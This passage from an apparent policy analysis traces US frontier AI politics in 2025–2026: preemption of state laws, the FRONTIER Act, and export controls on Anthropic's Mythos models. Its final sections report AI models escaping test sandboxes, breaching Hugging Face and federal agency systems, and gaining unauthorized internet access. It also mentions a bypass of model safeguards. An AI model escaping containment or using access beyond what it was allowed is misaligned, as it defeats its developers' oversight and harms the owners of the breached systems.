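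SB 315 therefore counts against the popular version of Wilson's claim, since entrepreneurs passed it without a scandal or crisis. It is stronger evidence than SB 53 because it includes the audits that California gave up, but weaker because two of the companies that would pay for the audits had asked for the law. A law that let outsiders delay a profitable release would cost developers much more, and OpenAI has said that states should leave such technical reviews to federal experts.

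## The attempt to override state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried since May 2025 to use preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to stop states from regulating AI. Their first proposal would have suspended state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By the summer of 2026, the main proposals combined preemption with federal safety duties much like those in California, New York and Illinois. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

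### Relief for a few or for everyone

On a simple reading, preemption is client politics. If Congress overrode the safety rule in the earlier invented example, each developer would save $10 million a year and each resident would lose about 30 cents. The developers would have good reason to lobby for this, and hardly anyone would have a financial reason to resist.

Supporters of preemption reply that state laws burden far more people than a few developers. A company that sells software nationwide may have to follow 50 sets of rules and perhaps build different versions of a product. Small companies have more trouble absorbing that cost, and customers pay part of it through higher prices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly describes the government's goal as replacing a patchwork of state laws to reduce companies' compliance costs. If the supporters are right, the benefits of preemption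 are diffuse too, and the politics is closer to majoritarian.

Supporters of preemption have a stronger argument against some state laws than others. A law on AI in hiring can affect any business that screens job applicants, but the frontier laws put most of their duties on a few large companies. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that very different state laws could create the patchwork that supporters of preemption feared, but that similar ones could become the basis for a common standard. The three frontier laws that states have passed since then are mostly similar. Overriding them would mainly help the largest developers, while overriding every state AI law would also help many smaller firms.

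### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that made AI easier to develop or use. It would have blocked state laws on AI in hiring and on chatbots as well as frontier safety laws.

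A long budget bill suits client politics because few people read all of it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill, which can pass with a simple majority.

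But several organized groups each had something specific to lose. State officials would have lost authority, and 40 attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to object. Child-safety advocates, including Common Sense Media, would have lost state laws they had won or were campaigning for. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a performer's voice from AI imitation. The AI industry was divided. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt.

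Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies would use this condition to attack the laws the compromise was supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after announcing it and led the effort to remove the moratorium. When the Senate voted on July 1, 2025, only Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

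The 99 to 1 vote overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed. The sequence still fits Wilson's view that clients do best when nobody is paying attention. The provision passed the House while some of its supporters were unaware of it, and failed after the people it would hurt learned about it.

Publicity probably worked so quickly because it reached groups that already had staff, members and friends in the Senate. The moratorium began as something close to client politics, but it was so broad that it also threatened people who could fight back. A provision that only weakened protection against future AI disasters would have had fewer opponents.

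### Exempting the organized opponents

Republican leaders tried again that fall, using the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". The same article cites a Forbes profile of a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws. One of the main groups defending the laws was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which gets funding from donors concerned about AI safety.

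President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one put pressure on the states. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not override state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own purchases of AI.

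In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud, and could still decide where companies build data centers and how state agencies use AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

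These exemptions resemble what Cameron calls judo politics, a deliberate change in which groups line up on each side. Child-safety and consumer advocates would keep the laws they cared about most and would have less reason to oppose the recommendations. The frontier safety laws got no exemption, and their beneficiaries are the least able to organize. The recommendations were narrower than the 2025 moratorium but in some ways a better example of client politics.

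The White House treats development differently because a developer in San Francisco trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules affect people who cannot vote there. This is a good argument for federal rules, but not for making them weaker than the state rules they replace.

### The draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two other members of each party joined them. The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as cybersecurity and layoffs caused by AI.

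According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

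In exchange, the draft would have put most of the states' safety duties into federal law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. Every six months, a federally licensed auditor would have judged whether their precautions were adequate. This goes further than Illinois's annual check on whether a company has kept its own promises. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers would have had to report some safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

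The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. ARI had been running advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, said the draft turned the current floor for state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". States may set stricter rules than a federal floor requires, but they may not exceed a federal ceiling.

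Part of the problem was that developing a model is hard to separate from using one. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could override all three frontier laws. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

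### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 with the same four colleagues. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets three levels of duties, each including the duties of the level before it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
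| **Large** | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| **Very large** | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Have a licensed outside organization assess at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate |

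The spending test would cover a well-funded company with little revenue so far, which the states' revenue tests can miss. Officials could raise the thresholds later but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to build.

The assessments are the most ambitious part of the bill. In each one, the outside organization would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, recommend corrections, and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have to say what it planned to do. The bill does not require developers to follow every recommendation, though later regulations might.

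If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A company that defied the order could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power.

The bill also changed several of the June draft's preemption terms. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate the use of AI. A state attorney general could request the federal reports and sue developers for violating the federal law. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the bill's had no end date.

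Some of the bill's effects are uncertain because it does not define "new". It might even leave a state free to ban the release of dangerous models, as New York's Legislature tried to do in 2025, since a simple ban does not clearly belong to any of the three areas. A more practical problem is that preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits, praised the bill but asked the sponsors not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

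Narrower preemption won over some of the June draft's critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft because it would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules. The group later called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)" for managing frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. In the same office's *What They’re Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53, described it as a step in the right direction but said important issues remained.

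Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still criticized the preemption clause and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers in a section that the sponsors left out of the new bill.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor from Indiana, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model. California's law requires this only if someone is hurt.

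The incident probably made the bill easier to defend, but it cannot explain why the sponsors wrote it, because they had published most of its safety duties seven weeks before it happened. The bill still had not passed the House in early September, when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Drug reformers in 1962 got a law within three months of a newspaper story, but their bill had already reached the Senate floor.

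### The Senate negotiations

Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were leading Senate talks on a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others familiar with the negotiations. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many.

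The bargaining had moved a long way by September 2026. Cruz, who had tried in June 2025 to suspend state laws without replacing them, was now helping to negotiate a federal power to stop a release. Less than a year before, New York's governor had removed a milder version of that rule from the RAISE Act. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Cruz canceled a committee meeting on the bill before the August recess, saying child safety legislation should come first. In September he said only that the committee might hold one.

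### What developers would get in return

A developer might accept federal duties to avoid stricter state ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a federal law would cost a developer $15 million a year and existing state laws cost it $10 million. The developer then has no reason to want the federal law. But if it expects states to keep adding requirements until they cost $30 million a year, the federal law would save it $15 million a year.

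Because the existing frontier laws are so similar, preemption would benefit developers mainly by blocking laws that states have not yet passed. This gives state legislators some influence in Washington, because each time they pass or seriously consider a strict bill, developers have a reason to accept more regulation from Congress in exchange for preemption. The similarity of the laws also gives some support to Carson's objection, since states would mainly lose their ability to respond to problems nobody has noticed yet.

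The FRONTIER Act would also benefit developers by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials tried to use any other means to do so. Companies that worry about sudden orders from the White House might value this protection as much as relief from state laws.

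The licensed assessors would gain too. The largest developers would have to buy their services, and people hurt in a catastrophe could sue the assessors only over willful misconduct. Public supporters of the bill included AVERI and Fathom, which called for a competitive market of independent verifiers. Legislators should examine this concentrated benefit, though neither group's support proves a financial motive.

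OpenAI provides the best evidence that developers would accept federal duties in exchange for preemption of state laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) describes the company's June 2 blueprint as a plan to write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. OpenAI published it two days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic's leaked draft from October also combined federal duties with preemption.

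The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole. Industry groups were among the critics of the June draft, and the supporters Trahan's office quoted in July included no frontier developer. A company can more easily endorse federal rules in general than a bill that lets officials shut down its newest model.

The bargain combines two kinds of politics, because safety duties put concentrated costs on developers while preemption gives the same companies a concentrated benefit. A policy entrepreneur who offers both may reduce the industry's opposition without waiting for a scandal, much as Scott Wiener did in California by making the duties cheaper. Unlike Wiener's approach, the bargain would require the public to give up future state laws. Safety groups have enough money and staff to demand better terms, and the change from the June draft to the July bill suggests that they got them.

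### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take control in January 2027. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) describes the result as upending Republican plans to override state AI and privacy laws. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Trahan plans to propose that independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards, and that the law make clear when companies are responsible for harm their AI systems cause. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says Democrats also want AI executives to testify. Hearings could give a policy entrepreneur the kind of publicity Ribicoff and Kefauver used in the 1960s.

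Trump could veto any of these bills and has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to pass a modest bill. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, instead predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it.

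Hashim's early estimate was that Democrats could have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. They would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House to override a veto if every member voted. They could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025.

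Preemption may survive as a concession in negotiations. Democrats have less need to offer it to the industry than they did in July, but they still need the president's signature, and the White House has wanted to override state laws since 2025. Some developers may settle for the federal minimum that Amodei described in December. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

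## The Mythos model and federal control of releases

While Congress argued over preemption, the Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models without a new law. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and a few other organizations so they could look for weaknesses in their own products first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Mythos had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026).

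The announcement involved no attack and no victims, but within ten weeks the government had forced Anthropic to take down two newer models. The episode is a useful test of how a crisis affects frontier AI politics, partly because it is unclear whether it was a crisis in the usual sense.

### From hands-off to an executive order

The administration had spent more than a year resisting AI regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about Mythos. According to the James Madison Institute, *The New York Times* reported in May that the White House was considering a review of new models before release, with the National Security Agency (NSA) among the first to see them. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a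 licensing system like the FDA's. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers."

Officials drafted a much milder order, under which companies could choose to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan, and Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign it on May 21, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had all called him to object. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. A source told Axios that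 the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump said the order might endanger the American lead over China.

Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical, slightly less ambitious order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had revived the withdrawn draft. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the White House that it could not put off an order forever, because their models would keep getting more powerful. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that both versions were voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, but that the final order cut the 90 days to 30.

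The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Because the test measures only cyber capabilities, the order does not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is bad at hacking.

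### The June 12 letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company would need a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, even a foreign employee working in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

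The government worried about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself.

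On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to regain access to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and both models returned the next day.

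OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was acting at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Axios reported that the government approved a broad launch on July 8.

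### Old powers for a new purpose

Officials' power to stop a release came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress had passed to control sales of sensitive technology abroad. The executive order gave them no such power. As a separate Just Security article points out, a president cannot create a permit system by order unless a statute already allows it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Act, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a company that it needs a license when its product might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department does this through an "is-informed letter", a private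 notice to a single company. Kessler said such letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. The department had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Using such a letter on an AI model was new and legally doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that authority. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls within three weeks,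 so the courts may never settle the question.

Export law is also a poor substitute for a safety law. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept selling both models to Americans, including American criminals. And the letter set no general standard that other developers could follow.

An executive order needs only the president's approval, so the administration could act without Congress. This also made the order easy to block. A few phone calls stopped it in May, and a few aides revived it less than two weeks later. Trump or a future president could revoke it just as quickly.

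### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now has a licensing system in practice. He says no single step created it, but that the steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 only after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

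Kessler's testimony supports this. When a House member asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's process. A company that expects such a letter therefore has good reason to volunteer.

In the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the government approves private companies' releases. The report also cites two people who said the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

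Conner's argument is the stronger one for the largest developers, since none of them can safely assume that the government would tolerate a refusal. But the system lacks much of what makes licensing predictable, because license applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal a denial. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies agreed to the finished framework at a White House meeting, but the government kept the text private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the online journal Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

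Secret rules also make favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's release while approving a competitor's. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. On the day it shut down its models, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

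People who usually disagree about regulation criticized the arrangement. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, thought the June order could let officials control other parts of AI development, including what models are allowed to output. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Both could be right, because the government can put heavy pressure on a developer under this system, but the public cannot check whether that pressure makes anyone safer.

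### A warning from the manufacturer

Mythos meets one part of Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event, because Anthropic's announcement told ordinary people and most officials about the danger at the same time. Unlike an oil spill or a drug disaster, Mythos had hurt nobody, and its developer chose when to disclose the danger and how to describe it. Such a warning is persuasive because companies rarely volunteer that their products are dangerous, but it also advertises the product's abilities. Officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, however, because the company had shared the model with the government.

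The audience that mattered most in the response to Mythos was also small, made up of Treasury, White House and national security officials and the banks and software companies they were trying to protect. Thalidomide and the General Motors scandal, by contrast, helped reformers in Congress because millions of people read about them.

Many of these potential victims could tell that they were at risk, unlike the beneficiaries of a typical frontier AI safety rule. Mythos gave banks good reason to think they would be early targets of AI-assisted hacking, and each had a great deal to lose. Part of the benefit of controlling such models had therefore become concentrated, which moves the issue toward interest-group politics. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and interprets this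 as a sign of how much the administration cared about the financial sector. This suggests that officials were worried about the banks, but it does not show that the banks lobbied for the order.

Public opinion seems to have mattered less. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release, but he called off the signing later that week. The next day the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a poll in which 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The order Trump signed in June did not give the government that power.

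### How much Mythos caused

The case that Mythos led to the executive order is fairly strong. An administration that had opposed AI regulation from the start began planning review within weeks of the announcement, and the officials involved were worried about the same abilities that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 added to the concern because it did almost as well in hacking tests. Without Mythos, another model might have prompted a similar order a few months later.

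The June 12 letter is harder to explain. Mythos had been public knowledge for two months by then, and the immediate trigger was the report that someone could bypass the safeguards on the newer models. Another possible motive was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In February, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials wanted to punish Anthropic more than they feared the model. Thierer said the administration's priority was apparently "taking down Anthropic", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

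Some evidence supports this view. According to Kahn, even before the letter, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies but had not applied the same scrutiny to GPT-5.5. But the government also delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6, and an administration interested only in punishment would probably not have lifted the controls after 18 days. Officials may have had a real security concern and still acted more harshly because the company was Anthropic.

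### Who acted and who paid

Bessent has the best claim to be the policy entrepreneur behind the executive order. He warned the banks, led much of the administration's response to Mythos, and worked with Wiles and Cairncross to revive the order. He also had a diplomatic reason to want it. WIRED reports that he hoped to explore a similar framework with China, and that those talks had to wait until the administration settled its domestic policy.

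Bessent needed to persuade only one person, who worked in the same building as his allies, so unlike Nader and Kefauver he did not have to make voters care or find a villain. Anthropic helped by supplying the alarming evidence and supporting the order. The June 12 letter had no obvious entrepreneur, unless the report about Jassy is correct, and even then Lutnick already had the authority he used.

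The executive order cost developers little, since leading companies were already giving models to the Commerce Department for testing. The export controls were much more expensive. Suppose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 brought in $20 million a day (an invented figure). Eighteen days offline would have cost Anthropic $360 million in revenue, as much as 36 years of complying with the safety rule in the earlier example, at $10 million a year. Multiplying daily revenue by days offline probably overstates the loss, because some customers would have switched to Anthropic's older models. OpenAI lost nearly two weeks of broad sales of GPT-5.6. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 also lost access to it without warning.

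Some companies gained an advantage over others. A trusted partner can use a powerful model to fix its software, and perhaps for other work, before its competitors can, and large developers that have read the private framework are better placed than small ones that have not. Wilson associated such concentrated benefits with client politics, and companies have reason to seek them quietly. Even so, some in the industry found the uncertainty so bad that they wanted to return to the Biden administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

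### The incidents of summer and autumn

The next events looked more like a conventional crisis because AI systems broke into real computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

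In September the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at two federal agencies and tried to hack the website of a third. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On October 9 Anthropic reported that, during tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies.

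After the autumn incidents, OpenAI cut off live internet access for frontier training, and Anthropic did the same for its internal evaluations. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August and set up automated monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that if the monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause the training or test unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures could prevent a repeat, but each company wrote its own and can generally change them. California's SB 53 partly limits that freedom by binding a large developer to any such measure in its published safety framework.

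The White House also preferred a voluntary approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that it announced an accord with AI companies on September 29 and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Pact as 'President of the Unites States'* (2026) describes the accord's safety commitments as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to a Deadline report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The accord came after some of the incidents, but that alone does not show that they caused it, and the administration had been negotiating voluntary arrangements with the same companies since the spring.

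None of the main frontier AI bills in Congress had become law by early December. That is weak evidence that the incidents had no effect, because only two months had passed since Anthropic's report and an election had taken up much of that time. The 1938 drug law passed about eight months after the Elixir deaths. If Congress does pass a law in 2027, its sponsors will probably cite the hacks, but they will also have a new Democratic majority and a bill that other members wrote before the autumn. A requirement missing from the earlier bills, such as limits on internet access while a developer trains or tests a model, would be better evidence that the incidents influenced the law.
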